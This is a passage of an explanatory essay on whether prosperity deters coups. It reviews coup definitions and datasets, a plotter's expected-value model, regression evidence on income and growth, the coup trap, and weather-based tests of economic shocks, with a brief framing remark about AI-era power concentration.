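# Does Shared Prosperity Deter Seizures of Power? Evidence from Coups and What It Says About AI

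## What is a coup, and how could prosperity deter one?

A coup d'état, or coup, is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other members of a state's elite to remove the country's leader. Researchers have counted close to 500 attempts since 1950, about half of them successful. Africa and the Americas have had the most, Europe has had hardly any, and a handful of countries have had ten or more. Social scientists have looked to economics for part of the explanation, because coups happen mostly in poor countries and more often when growth is slow. If hardship helps cause coups, prosperity might deter them. Some writers on AI governance similarly suggest that if the gains from advanced AI reach most people, fewer of them will help a small group seize power.

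### What counts as a coup

In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), the political scientists Powell and Thyne define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Many later studies start from this definition.

Each part of the definition excludes some events. The target must be the chief executive. The Argentine military forced out President Frondizi's cabinet in 1959, but this was not a coup because Frondizi stayed in office. The perpetrators must come from inside the state, which excludes rebel armies, crowds and foreign invaders such as the Tanzanian army that drove out Idi Amin in 1979. Mosaddeq's fall in Iran in 1953 counts because Iranians carried it out, whatever help the CIA gave. Civilians in government can also attempt coups, as Senegal's prime minister,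 Mamadou Dia, did in 1962. He failed because the army would not follow him. Powell and Thyne point out that a list of purely military attempts would miss cases like his and so overstate how often coups succeed. An attempt counts even if nobody dies, but it must be visible. Plots and rumours don't count, partly because governments invent plots to justify repression.

Under the same rules, a coup succeeds if its leaders hold power for at least seven days. The 1991 Soviet coup counts as a failure because the plotters removed Gorbachev for only three days. Powell and Thyne admit that a week is somewhat arbitrary. The alternative was to judge whether the plotters installed the government they wanted, but their aims are hard to know because coup leaders almost always claim to want democracy.

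The definition excludes self-coups, in which a leader in office unlawfully seizes extra power. Powell and Thyne removed 52 such events from their candidate list, including Syrian premier Khaled el-Azm's 1962 bid for extraconstitutional control. Most coup statistics therefore concern people trying to take office, and are only indirect evidence about presidents who refuse to leave it.

Other lists use different criteria. Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier datasets, checked 1,259 alleged coups against news archives and discarded about 800. For many of these, they found no evidence that anything had happened. Others were plots that were never carried out, or fighting by insurgents. The *Coup d'État Project*, run by the Cline Center at the University of Illinois, is broader. It lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026, made up of 472 realized coups, 408 attempts and 281 conspiracies that Powell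 and Thyne would leave out. It also counts rebels as possible initiators, and it includes 66 events that the Cline Center reviewed after Powell and Thyne had discarded them. The Center for Systemic Peace, which keeps another long-running list, added some cases after checking its entries against Powell and Thyne's. The lists overlap heavily and are not independent, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it looks.

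### How many, where and when

Powell and Thyne counted 457 coup attempts in 94 states from 1950 to 2010, of which 227 succeeded. Africa had 169 of the attempts, the Americas 145, the Middle East 72, Asia 59 and Europe 12. *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, by the economists Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), extended the series to 2011 and used 465 coups, about half of them successful. Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s, with twelve successful coups in both 1963 and 1966, then rose again in the mid-1970s and the early 1990s before declining. The success rate was higher in the later years, with 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeding.

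Pew Research Center (2017) reported ten successful coups in Thailand since the Second World War, more than in any other country, and eight each in Bolivia and Syria. Sudan has had the most coup attempts in Africa, with 18 since 1950, according to Intelpoint's *While Sudan records the highest coup attempts in Africa*.

Later totals are less certain. NoonPost, a news site, cites Powell and Thyne's updated data for 492 attempts worldwide and 220 in Africa. The world total is 35 higher than in the original article and the African total is 51 higher, but new coups alone could not raise the African total by more than the world total. Either Powell and Thyne have recoded older events or the site has the figures slightly wrong. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) lists 112 "attempts" and 111 successes in Africa up to 2025. The 112 are almost certainly the failures,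 which would make the total 223.

Africa has seen a new wave of coups. Yekple and Mitkov count eleven there between 2020 and 2025. Modern Ghana's *Africa coups* (2025) lists ten successful coups in the same years: two each in Mali and Burkina Faso, and one each in Guinea, Sudan, Niger, Gabon, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau. The difference is probably Chad, which Yekple and Mitkov include.

Whether the latest case, in Niger, counts as a coup attempt depends on the definition. On 29 August 2026 soldiers fought forces loyal to the ruling junta in the capital, Niamey. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) describes this as an apparent attempt to seize power, while ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) calls it a mutiny. Mutinies count as coups only if they target the chief executive. allAfrica's *The Palace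 Guard Against the Trenches* (2026) reports fighting near the presidential palace and the state television station, which suggests a coup attempt. Powell entered it as an attempt the same day but marked the entry as tentative and warned that larger updates would soon bring substantial revisions to the data, so any exact total is provisional.

### The plotter's choice

Why would anyone try? About half of those who do try fail, and failure can mean prison, exile or execution. Gassebner and colleagues borrow the economist Gary Becker's treatment of crime, in which an offender compares the expected value of the act with the value of leaving things alone. A plotter acts if

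p × B + (1 − p) × C > S

Here p is the probability that the coup succeeds. B is the payoff of success, or the prize, which is what those who seize power gain by holding it. C is the payoff of failure, which is normally negative. S is the value of the status quo, the life the plotter keeps by doing nothing.

Suppose a colonel values his present life, including his pay, pension and standing, at 10, ruling the country at 100, and a failed coup at −50. If he thinks a coup has a one-half chance of success, its expected value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−50) = 25. That is more than 10, so he attempts it. At a probability of 0.3, the expected value is −5, so he does not. He breaks even at 0.4. In general, the break-even probability is what he loses by failing divided by the difference in value between success and failure, or (S − C) / (B − C), where S is the value of his present life, B the value of ruling,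 and C the value of a failed coup.

Now let the country grow richer. The numbers below are invented, but the direction of each change follows from the formula.

| Case | S | B | C | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 100 | −50 | 0.40 |
| His present life improves | 25 | 100 | −50 | 0.50 |
| Only the prize grows | 10 | 160 | −50 | 0.29 |
| Both improve | 25 | 160 | −50 | 0.36 |
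| Present life and prize both grow 2.5 times | 25 | 250 | −50 | 0.25 |

When only the colonel's own life improves, he has more to lose and wants better odds before attempting a coup. People usually mean this effect when they say that prosperity deters coups. But a richer country is also a bigger prize. If the prize rises from 100 to 160 while his own life improves, the break-even point falls, making him easier to tempt. Around a break-even point of 0.4, a 2.5-point increase in the prize cancels a one-point improvement in his present life.

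The last row is a problem for the optimistic view. Growth that multiplies all wealth in the same proportion makes a coup more attractive, because the pain of prison stays the same. This may not hold, though, because the payoffs measure satisfaction rather than money. Someone who is already comfortable may care much less about the next million, in which case the value of the prize grows more slowly than the treasury. The formula doesn't determine how much more slowly, so that has to be estimated from data.

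The kind of wealth also matters. Gassebner and colleagues expect the prize for seizing power to be larger where natural resources are abundant, property rights are insecure, inequality is high and the state is big. A coup is less likely to disrupt an oil field than an economy that depends on trade and contracts. Powell and Chacha (2016), in *Economic interdependence and post-coup democratization*, argue that coups scare off the investment and trade that complex economies depend on, so the new rulers inherit less than their predecessors had. Their example is Côte d'Ivoire, where income per head fell 17 percent, from $1,847 in 1998 to $1,531 in 2000, with a coup in between. One country over two years is not enough evidence to tell how much of that drop the coup caused.

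The prize also depends on how long the winner can keep it. In *Electoral Reversals*, Goemans and Marinov (2011) give a second version of the plotter's choice, which values failure at zero and everything else from 0 to 1. The plotter acts if the chance of seizing power, multiplied by the value of power, is at least as great as the value of the status quo. Power is worth either his chance of holding on without an election or the policies that an election would bring, whichever is better for him. Suppose the coup has an even chance of succeeding. If he is 80 percent sure of holding on afterwards, the attempt is worth 0.4. If foreign donors will press him for elections and he is only 40 percent sure, and an election would be worth even less to him, the attempt is worth 0.2. An officer whose status quo is worth 0.3 would act in the first case but not the second. Goemans and Marinov found that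 74 percent of successful coups after 1990 led to competitive elections within five years, whereas most earlier coup-makers kept power, and they think this smaller prize may help to explain why coups became rarer. If so, the prize has lately grown again. Yekple and Mitkov report that the coup leaders in Chad and Gabon held elections solely to entrench themselves, and that none of the other African coups of 2020–25 had brought back civilian rule.

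Prosperity can also change a coup's odds of success, again in both directions. Gassebner and colleagues argue that bad times help plotters coordinate, because each can expect the others, and much of the public, to accept a change of government. Poor countries may also lack institutions around which people could organise resistance. A rich treasury can pay for the ruler's protection, but it can also pay for more soldiers and better equipment, which make the army more capable of staging a coup.

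The formula covers only the plotter, but he also needs insiders, the officers and officials whose cooperation a seizure of power requires. An insider who expects the coup to go ahead without him makes a different comparison from the plotter's. He must consider his bystander payoff, which is what he will receive if he stays out and the coup succeeds. This payoff helps to set his joining threshold, the lowest probability of success at which joining beats staying out. Prosperity that people keep whoever governs raises the bystander payoff, which gives an insider less reason to join and perhaps less reason to resist.

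### Three things "prosperity" can mean

Much of the confusion in this subject comes from using "prosperity" to mean three different things: the level of income, usually national income per head; its growth from year to year; and its distribution among the country's people or among its soldiers.

A country's income level and short-term changes in its economy affect a plotter's choice differently. High income tends to raise both what plotters already have and what they would gain by taking power. A bad year makes their present lives worse but, if the country soon recovers, barely changes the long-run value of holding power. A poor country that is growing may therefore face quite different risks from a rich one in recession. UNDP (2026), the United Nations' development agency, sorts the causes of the 2025 events in Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau and Benin into structural roots, more immediate political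 dynamics and short-term triggers. Income level belongs with the structural roots, while a sudden slump is much closer to a trigger.

How prosperity is shared determines whose status quo improves. In Niger, according to allAfrica's account of the August 2026 mutiny, the presidential guard has had the best equipment and the safest postings since the 2023 coup, while regular units in the southwest and along the borders lose men to jihadist groups. The mutineers came from the front line. An average for the whole army, let alone the whole country, would hide this difference between units.

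### How researchers test the claim

In theory, prosperity could make coups either more or less likely, so researchers turn to data. They usually start with a large country-year table, in which each row is one country in one year, such as Ghana in 1966. One column records whether there was a coup attempt (1) or not (0), and others record income, growth, type of government and so on. A regression then estimates how much the chance of a coup attempt changes as one of these other variables changes.

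Yearly data can lose the order of events. Fiji held elections in April 1987 and had coups in May and October, all of which would fall in a single row for 1987. Gassebner and colleagues therefore used monthly data for 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. That makes at most about 118,000 rows, fewer than 500 of which contain a coup. With events this rare, chance can strongly affect the results, and recoding a few cases can change them.

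Control variables help rule out rival explanations. Poor countries may also be more likely to have had a recent coup, which may make another one easier. By including both income and coup history in the regression, a researcher in effect compares countries with similar histories and different incomes. But researchers have proposed about a hundred causes of coups without agreeing on a standard set, which leaves them room to pick the controls that suit their theory. Gassebner and colleagues responded by running more than three million regressions on 66 proposed causes, changing the accompanying variables each time. They kept a factor if at least 90 percent of the distribution of its estimated effects lay on one side of zero. Slow growth met this standard, but income per head did not. The test is severe, and they warn that failing it does not prove a factor irrelevant, but the result is a good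 reason to treat income level and growth separately.

Fixed effects go a step further. The researcher gives every country its own baseline risk, so that the comparison runs between Bolivia in its good years and Bolivia in its bad ones, and no longer between Bolivia and Switzerland. Anything about a country that never changes, such as its geography or colonial past, then drops out, whether or not anyone has thought to measure it. This comes at a price for the study of poverty. National income moves slowly, and a country that stayed poor for the whole period contributes almost nothing to the estimate. Growth swings from year to year and suits the method much better. (Income per head also failed Gassebner and colleagues' test when they gave baselines to whole regions instead of countries, so fixed effects are not the only reason for its poor showing.)

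This evidence does not settle which way the causation runs. Coups damage growth, as the Ivorian figures suggest, and investors may leave a country on the edge of a coup before it happens. Gassebner and colleagues say plainly that their results are correlations. To identify causes, economists look for an instrumental variable, something that shifts income for reasons unconnected with politics and can affect coups only through income. Rainfall in a farming country is the standard example. Drought cuts the harvest and plotters can't cause it, so if coups become more frequent in the years after droughts, falling income is a plausible cause. But a drought may also drive people off the land into the capital, or bring in foreign aid that a new ruler could pocket. If either affects the likelihood of a coup, the estimate wrongly attributes that effect to income.

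## Do countries have coups because they are poor?

Coups happen mostly in poor countries, but poverty may not be the cause. Coups may make countries poor, or something else may cause both, such as a state too weak to collect taxes or control its army. Londregan and Poole (1990) tried to separate these explanations in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, and researchers were still using their model as a benchmark more than a decade later.

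### Estimating income and coups together

Londregan and Poole used data on 121 countries from 1950 to 1982, about 3,000 country-years, to estimate two equations jointly. The first predicts the chance that a coup overthrows the government from the country's income, growth, coup history and region. The second predicts income growth, with coups among the possible influences. Joint estimation matters because a single event, such as a collapse in the price of the main export, can both hurt the economy and unsettle the army. Someone who estimated either equation alone could mistake the effect of that event for an effect of coups on income, or of income on coups.

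They found that higher income made coups much less likely, while coups had little effect on later growth. A recent coup also made another more likely. According to the summary by Gassebner and colleagues, neither a country's latest growth rate nor its number of past coups had a consistent effect once recent coups were accounted for.

The economist Benjamin Friedman writes in The Globalist's *Thailand, Ghana and the Military "Coup Trap"* (2005) that in "one classic study" each doubling of income per head cut the chance of a successful coup by 40 to 70 percent, depending on the region. He doesn't name the study, but he says it proposed a "coup trap", so it is almost certainly Londregan and Poole's.

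Belkin and Schofer (2003), in *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk*, reran the model on 144 countries from 1960 to 2000 and found a smaller effect. Their coefficient on the logarithm of income is −0.412, so doubling income multiplies the odds of a coup by about 0.75. When they added domestic unrest, military rule and wars to the model, the coefficient changed only to −0.395. Their outcome appears to include failed attempts, which may partly explain why their estimate differs from Friedman's. Their model also includes a count of all coups in the previous ten years, which may absorb some of the effect of poverty.

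If a country with a 6 percent chance of a coup each year, roughly the average since 1950, doubled its income, the risk would fall to about 4.5 percent on Belkin and Schofer's estimate and to between 1.8 and 3.6 percent on Friedman's figures. Doubling takes 23 years at 3 percent growth per person, so a government can't expect a higher level of income to protect it much from its army within one term of office.

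### What the coup trap is

Londregan and Poole found that poverty raises the risk of a coup, and that each coup raises the risk of the next even if income stays the same. But they found that coups had little effect on growth. Their results therefore don't support one part of the common account of the coup trap, which is roughly how Friedman describes it. In that account, poverty leads to a coup, the coup damages the economy, and the deeper poverty leads to another coup.

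In Belkin and Schofer's rerun of the model, each coup in the previous ten years raises the odds of another by about 78 percent. Based on the income coefficient in the same equation, a country with one coup in the past decade would need about four times the income of a country with none to have the same risk.

One coup might lead to another for several reasons. Officers learn that a coup can work and that enough of their colleagues will go along with it. Belkin and Schofer add that a coup makes force look like an acceptable way to change governments and weakens the courts and legislatures that might resist the next attempt. The winners also have to fear coups by rival units. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, a master's project covering 150 countries and four decades, ranks the military's influence in government as by far the strongest predictor of coups and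 places a coup in the past five years among the top four. Past coups are themselves a source of military influence, so the two predictors may partly measure the same thing.

Later research has reopened the question of whether coups damage growth. *Political Man on Horseback* (Meyersson 2016) compares countries where a coup succeeded with countries where one failed. This is better than comparing countries that had coups with all others, because every country in the sample was unstable enough to have an attempt, and luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. In Chile in 1973, the plotters reportedly cut the phone lines of Admiral Montero, who was loyal to President Allende, and sabotaged his car. In Spain in 1981, the plotters left the king free to denounce them in public, and they soon gave up.

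Meyersson found that the effect depends on what kind of government falls. In more democratic countries, a successful coup lowered growth in income per head by as much as 1 to 1.3 percentage points a year over a decade, leaving people 10 to 12 percent poorer than they would otherwise have been. In autocracies, the estimated effects were smaller, positive and imprecise. Coups against elected governments were also followed by more debt, more severe economic crises and lower social spending, and they tended to reverse economic reforms. Whether a coup fails is not purely a matter of luck. A capable government may be better both at stopping coups and at running an economy, which would exaggerate the estimated damage. But Meyersson got similar results when he matched similar countries with and without coups, and when he followed countries over time.

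A more recent estimate suggests faster damage. *Uncertain Times* (2025), by Kevin Grier, Robin Grier and Henry Moncrieff, puts the loss at 10 to 12 percent of income per head within five years, according to a summary on PoliSciData, a political science teaching site. They attribute most of it to lower investment, a weaker rule of law and more repression.

Meyersson's results don't necessarily contradict Londregan and Poole's. He reports that only about a quarter of successful coups since 1950 overthrew democratically elected governments. If those coups lowered growth by 1 to 1.3 percentage points a year and the rest had no effect, the average effect over all coups would be only about 0.3 points. An effect that small is hard to detect in national income data, particularly the data available in 1990, and any growth gains from coups in autocracies would make it even harder to detect.

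Even with the larger estimates of the economic damage from coups, lost income explains little of the coup trap. If a coup leaves a country 12 percent poorer, Belkin and Schofer's income coefficient implies that the loss raises the odds of another coup by about 5 percent, compared with 78 percent for the coup itself. The trap is therefore mostly political, and a country that recovered economically after a coup would still have most of the added risk.

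### Why richer people might fight less

Londregan and Poole's result doesn't explain why income should protect a government. The usual answer is that extra money matters less to people who already have plenty.

The political scientist Adam Przeworski made this argument formally in *Democracy as an Equilibrium* (2005). In his model, parties that represent richer and poorer voters propose different ways of dividing the national income. After an election, each party either accepts the result or fights to set up a dictatorship. Fighting may win a bigger share of income, but people lose their freedom under a dictatorship, and Przeworski assumes that they value freedom equally whether they are rich or poor. In a poor country, a bigger share may lift people from hunger to comfort, so it can be worth fighting for. As income rises, a bigger share adds less to people's satisfaction, while losing freedom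 hurts as much as before. Above some level of income, every party does better by accepting the result, even when it loses.

Whether growth makes a faction less willing to fight for power depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. Suppose a faction can accept its present share of national income or fight for a share twice as large. If it fights and fails, it suffers a loss, such as prison, that does not depend on income. At the starting income, the gain from winning equals the loss from failing, so the faction fights only if its chance of winning is better than even. The table shows how this break-even chance changes as the country grows richer, under three assumptions about the value of an extra dollar.

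| National income | Dollar keeps its value | Value halves when income doubles | Value falls to a quarter when income doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

In the middle column, doubling national income doubles the dollars at stake but halves the value of each, so the incentive to fight stays the same. Growth discourages fighting only if the value of an extra dollar falls by more than half when income doubles. Przeworski's argument therefore requires more than rich people caring less about an extra dollar than poor people do.

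The argument also fits voters better than coup plotters, because Przeworski's parties represent millions of people, whereas a coup may enrich a few dozen. Holding power also brings status and protection from prosecution, and it is not obvious why these would become less valuable as a country grows richer. Someone who expects to be arrested when the government changes has a strong motive to seize power however rich the country is.

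### Is there a safe level of income?

Przeworski also reported that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with an income per head above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1975, the year before its army overthrew Isabel Perón. (The figure is in 1985 dollars, adjusted for differences in the cost of living.) About 70 democracies had collapsed in poorer countries. Above that income, 35 democracies had lasted a combined 1,000 years or so.

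That is strong evidence that rich democracies are safer, but weaker evidence of an income threshold above which they are completely safe. If an event has not happened in 1,000 independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. For 35 democracies, 0.3 percent a year would mean about one collapse per decade. Przeworski also set the threshold at the income of the richest democracy that had fallen so far, and such records tend to be broken eventually.

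His finding also covers different events from the coup statistics. It includes elected leaders who end democracy themselves, which Powell and Thyne don't count as coups, and leaves out coups against dictators. About three-quarters of successful coups overthrow unelected governments, so an income above which democracies are safe would not apply directly to most coups.

Thailand is the clearest later test. In a December 2005 article, Friedman contrasted it with Ghana as an example of how income shapes a country's politics. The two countries had almost the same income per head in 1980, but by 2005 Thailand's had reached $7,500 and Ghana's $2,200. Ghana's 1966 coup had begun a run of five military governments in 15 years. Nine months after the article appeared, the Thai army overthrew the elected government, and it did so again in 2014. Ghana has had no successful coup since 1981.

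The 2006 coup did not break Przeworski's rule by the figures of the time. Thailand's income per head of $7,500 was worth between $4,000 and $5,000 in 1985 prices, well below the $6,055 line. By 2014 it was about $15,000, or about $7,000 in 1985 prices, which is above the line. These conversions are rough, because statisticians regularly revise their estimates of what money buys in different countries, and a revision can move a country across the line. It is also debatable whether Thailand was still a democracy in May 2014, after a court had annulled that year's election and removed the prime minister. Even so, $6,055 is hard to defend as a guarantee after 2014. Richer countries have also had other takeovers, some of them by elected leaders rather than soldiers.

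The risk to a democracy generally falls as income rises, despite one or two exceptions. The exceptions suggest that the risk falls gradually, and that a country like Thailand, with a long history of coups, can remain vulnerable at an income that has protected others.

### Three million regressions

Gassebner and colleagues' three million regressions show how far Londregan and Poole's result depends on their choice of variables. Of the 66 proposed causes, the researchers put seven into every regression because each had appeared in at least a dozen of 42 earlier studies. These were income per head, growth in the previous year, democracy, whether the country had had a coup before, and three terms for the time since the last one. They then added every possible combination of up to three of the other 59 factors. For income alone, this gave about 34,000 regressions with a separate baseline for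 each region of the world and another 22,000 with one for each country.

For some of the main factors, the table below shows the share of regressions in which the factor was statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and the share of estimates on whichever side of zero has more. The second share runs from 0.5, an even split, to 1, and a factor passes at 0.9.

| Factor | Significant, region baselines | One side of zero | Significant, country baselines | One side of zero |
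|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income per head | 22% | 0.70 | 38% | 0.80 |
| Growth in the previous year | 79% | 0.96 | 69% | 0.93 |
| Any previous coup | 99% | 1.00 | 73% | 0.68 |
| Democracy | 1% | 0.62 | 20% | 0.53 |
| Government crises | 98% | 0.99 | 97% | 0.99 |
| Secure property rights | 68% | 0.91 | 83% | 0.95 |

Income failed the test and growth passed, which reverses Londregan and Poole's result and conflicts with most earlier studies. Of the 33 earlier studies that included income, 19 found a significant negative association with coups and none found a significant positive one. Only 8 of the 21 that included growth found a significant effect. Most other proposed causes also failed, including income inequality, oil production, military spending and army size. Factors that passed include purges, government repression and a lack of democratic neighbours.

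With region baselines, the coefficient for the effect of growth on the monthly chance of a coup attempt is −0.0148. Gassebner and colleagues don't state whether they recorded 10 percent growth as 10 or as 0.10. If they recorded it as 10, a ten-point drop in growth would add about 15 percentage points to the monthly risk, making a coup attempt about 85 percent likely within a year. That is far too high, since countries have had recessions of this size without a coup. They must have recorded it as 0.10, in which case the same drop adds about 0.15 percentage points to the monthly risk.

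A ten-point drop in growth, such as a change from 5 percent growth to a 5 percent contraction, raises the monthly risk of a coup by roughly 30 percent from its average of about 0.5 percent. The yearly risk goes from about 6 percent to just under 8. When each country has its own baseline, the coefficient is −0.0122 and the rise is about 25 percent. A ten-point drop is a severe slump, so ordinary fluctuations should matter much less. In a separate test, Gassebner and colleagues found no additional effect of growth falling below zero once they had included the growth rate itself.

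*Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters* (2000), by Galetovic and Sanhueza, found a similar pattern in 89 countries from 1950 to 1982, the same years that Londregan and Poole covered. A recession raised the chance of a coup attempt in the following year by 47 percent, while the income level had a weak effect. These are still associations, and studies based on weather data are a better test of cause.

With region baselines, the result for previous coups is the strongest in the table. The coefficient of 0.0132 adds 1.3 percentage points to the monthly risk just after a coup, more than twice the average risk, and the terms for time since the last coup then reduce it. With country baselines, the effect of having had any previous coup disappears, partly because the variable changes only once in a country's history, from "never" to "at least one", which gives the regression little variation to use.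 The terms for time since the last coup remain jointly significant in most of these regressions.

Bolivia may have had many coups because each made the next one easier, as the idea of a trap implies, or because something lasting about Bolivia kept producing them. In the second case, preventing one coup would not have reduced the risk of the next. The time since the last coup still matters when each country has its own baseline, which allows for such lasting differences. This suggests that the trap is partly real, but also that comparisons between countries exaggerate it.

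### Does income really not matter?

Income could fail the test because it has no effect, or because the regressions attribute its effect to other variables. Suppose poverty helped cause Ghana's coup in 1966, when a fall in cocoa prices had hit the economy, and that coup made later ones easier. A regression that includes coup history will attribute the later coups to the first, even though poverty helped start the series. The income coefficient then measures only the effect of poverty among countries with the same coup history.

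This narrower effect is the right one for a government that takes office after three coups, because it can't change that history and wants to know how higher income would affect its risk of another coup. Someone who asks whether development makes countries safer over fifty years needs the total effect, including the coups that a richer country would never have had, which the 2016 study doesn't measure.

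Some of income's effect could also come through weak institutions. Belkin and Schofer found direct evidence of this using an index of coup risk that combines the strength of civil society, the legitimacy of the regime, and whether the country had had a successful coup in the past ten years. When they added the index to Londregan and Poole's model, the income coefficient shrank by about 40 percent, from −0.412 to −0.239, but was still significant. They measured civil society by membership of international non-governmental organisations, which has a correlation of 0.63 with income. Some of the apparent effect of civil society may therefore be due to wealth, and vice versa.

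Institutions can't explain most of income's failure to predict coups in the 2016 study, however. Gassebner and colleagues added the extra factors at most three at a time, so each one, such as secure property rights, was in only about 5 percent of the regressions that tested income. All of those regressions included growth, democracy, coup history and regional or country baselines. Of these, coup history is the most likely to have absorbed the effect of poverty. The regional baselines also remove the contrast between Europe and Africa, but Londregan and Poole used regional baselines too and still found a large effect of poverty, so the baselines can't be the whole explanation.

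The effect of income on coup risk may also differ between countries. The 2016 regressions assume that doubling income changes the risk by the same number of percentage points everywhere. That can't be right for Norway, where the risk is already close to zero, and including such countries pulls the estimated effect towards zero. Belkin and Schofer cite research in which growing wealth made coups more common among poor countries and less common among moderately wealthy ones. If that is true, a straight line fitted to all countries would average the two effects and show little of either.

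In the 2016 results with region baselines, the average estimate implies that doubling income lowers the yearly risk of a coup by less than 0.2 percentage points. Two standard errors either side of that estimate give a range from a cut of about a sixth of the risk to a rise of about a tenth. Even the largest cut in that range is far smaller than the 40 to 70 percent in Friedman's account, so if income has an effect that large, most of it must work through coup history. With country baselines, the average estimate is a cut of 1.4 percentage points, or about a quarter of the risk, which matches Belkin and Schofer's estimate. But the standard error is as large as the estimate, so the true effect could be anything from a cut of 70 percent to a rise of about a quarter.

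First coups can't be explained by earlier coups, so they offer another way to test whether poverty matters. Belkin and Schofer counted a coup or attempt as a country's first if the country had had none since 1945. For these cases, Londregan and Poole's model can rely only on income and region. It gave early warning of 73 percent of them, but 94 percent of its warnings were false alarms. Many false alarms were inevitable, because a warning meant only a predicted risk above 3 percent in that year. This gives some support to the idea that poverty matters most before the first coup, and that a country's own history of coups matters more afterward. But it doesn't show how much of the model's success came from income and how much from knowing which countries were in Africa or Latin America.

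## Does an economic downturn set off a coup?

Slow growth passed Gassebner and colleagues' test, but their regressions could not show whether slumps cause coups. Political scientists had argued about this in 2014, after soldiers in Lesotho moved against the government and the prime minister, Tom Thabane, fled to South Africa. Some observers had thought a coup there unlikely because most people supported democracy. Naunihal Singh replied on Good Authority, a political science site, that plotters take little notice of public opinion. He had spent 300 hours talking with participants in ten coup attempts in Ghana, who had hardly considered how the population would react.

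Singh also analysed every coup attempt from 1950 to 2000. Most countries have no continuous opinion polls for those years, so he used economic growth as a stand-in for public opinion, reasoning that people are happier with their government in good years. If public opinion influenced plotters, coup attempts should be rarer when growth is high. He reported no relationship between growth and coup attempts.

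Nam Kyu Kim, another political scientist, replied a week later that downturns and coups are linked. He argued that others had missed the link because growth figures are unreliable and because they had treated all slumps alike. *Revisiting Economic Shocks and Coups* (Kim 2016) presents the full study.

Singh's result was not unusual. Krishnarajan's literature review in *Economic Growth and Coup Attempts*, an early conference draft, found that older studies mostly linked coups to bad economic years, while most recent ones, with more data and better methods, did not. Many of the recent studies included growth only as a control variable, so other variables, such as unrest, may have absorbed its effect. But when Powell (2012) dropped such variables to check, growth still made no difference. By contrast, *Political Fragility* (2024), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Cebotari,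 Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, lists Alesina, Özler, Roubini and Swagel's *Political Instability and Economic Growth* (1996) among the works that found low income and slow growth to be robust correlates of coups and civil wars.

### Four records of the same growth

Kim compared four widely used records of income per head: Gleditsch's series, the Maddison data, the Penn World Table and the World Bank's World Development Indicators. The correlations between their annual growth rates range from 0.49 to 0.78, where 1 would be perfect agreement, although all four are meant to measure the same growth. Growth is hardest to measure in poor countries, where most coups happen.

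Kim used each record to estimate how much the chance of a coup attempt rises when growth falls by one standard deviation, a typical swing of 6 to 8 percentage points. The four estimated increases ranged from 0.08 to 0.6 percentage points and differed in precision. A researcher's choice of record could therefore determine whether growth seemed to matter.

Random errors also make a real effect look smaller. If many recorded slumps are ordinary years with bad statistics, the risk of a coup in "slump" years will look close to normal. If the errors in the four records are independent, a correlation of 0.49 means that about half of the variation in recorded growth is error, and the estimated effect is about half the true one. Doubling Kim's largest estimate gives 1.2 points, about what Gassebner and colleagues' figures imply for a seven-point drop in growth. The correction could be larger, because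 the four records draw on some of the same national statistics and may contain the same errors.

### Passing slumps and lasting ones

Kim's second argument is that a slump's effect on coups depends on whether the economy recovers. Any slump makes a coup more likely to succeed, because the government is weaker and more people want it gone. If the economy soon recovers, the country is worth as much to a new ruler as before, but a permanent loss makes it worth less, which may cancel out the better odds of success.

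The colonel from the plotter's formula illustrates this, again with invented numbers. He values a failed coup at −50 and his present life at 10.

| Situation | Chance of success | Prize | Expected value of a coup | Does he try? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 0.35 | 100 | 2.5 | No |
| Passing slump | 0.45 | 100 | 17.5 | Yes |
| Lasting slump | 0.45 | 70 | 4 | No |

At the higher odds, a fall in the prize from 100 to about 83 is enough to stop him. A lasting slump would probably also cut his pay, which makes doing nothing less attractive. In the last row, he would still do nothing if the value of his present life fell from 10 to 7, but he would act if it fell to 3. In theory, then, a lasting slump could make a coup either less likely, by shrinking the prize, or more likely, by cutting his pay, and only data can show which effect is stronger.

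### Weather as a test

Kim used changes in rainfall and temperature to study short slumps and changes in oil prices to study long ones. Dry or hot years reduce growth, but the next harvest usually recovers. Oil prices affect national income for years.

The weather part adapts a method from *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti, 2004), which used rainfall as an instrumental variable for growth in 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. It found that a five-point drop in growth raised the chance of civil conflict in the following year by more than 12 points. The researcher first estimates how much growth changes with the weather, then tests whether coups are more frequent in years when the weather alone would predict low growth. In the simplest case, the effect of growth on coup risk is the weather's effect on coup risk divided by its effect on growth. If a drought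 cuts growth by 2 points and raises the chance of a coup attempt by 3 points, each lost point of growth adds 1.5 points of risk, and a seven-point drop adds 10.5.

Those numbers are invented, but the result is close to Kim's. With weather as the instrument, a one-standard-deviation drop in growth raised the chance of a coup attempt by about 9 to 11 percentage points, whichever of the four records he used. That agreement supports the method, because errors in national accounts are unrelated to rainfall and so should not distort the result. Growth changes driven by oil prices had little effect on coups, as Kim had predicted.

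### Is the effect too large to believe?

Coups are rare, so an effect of 9 to 11 points is very large. Cebotari and colleagues report coups or attempts in 2.6 percent of country-years from 1970 to 2019, and Krishnarajan reports 4.7 percent for 147 countries from 1962 to 2005. Adding 10 points to these rates would raise the yearly risk to between 12 and 15 percent, or three to five times its normal level. In Miguel and colleagues' study, by contrast, African countries were in civil conflict in 27 percent of country-years, so an extra 12 points raised the risk by only about half.

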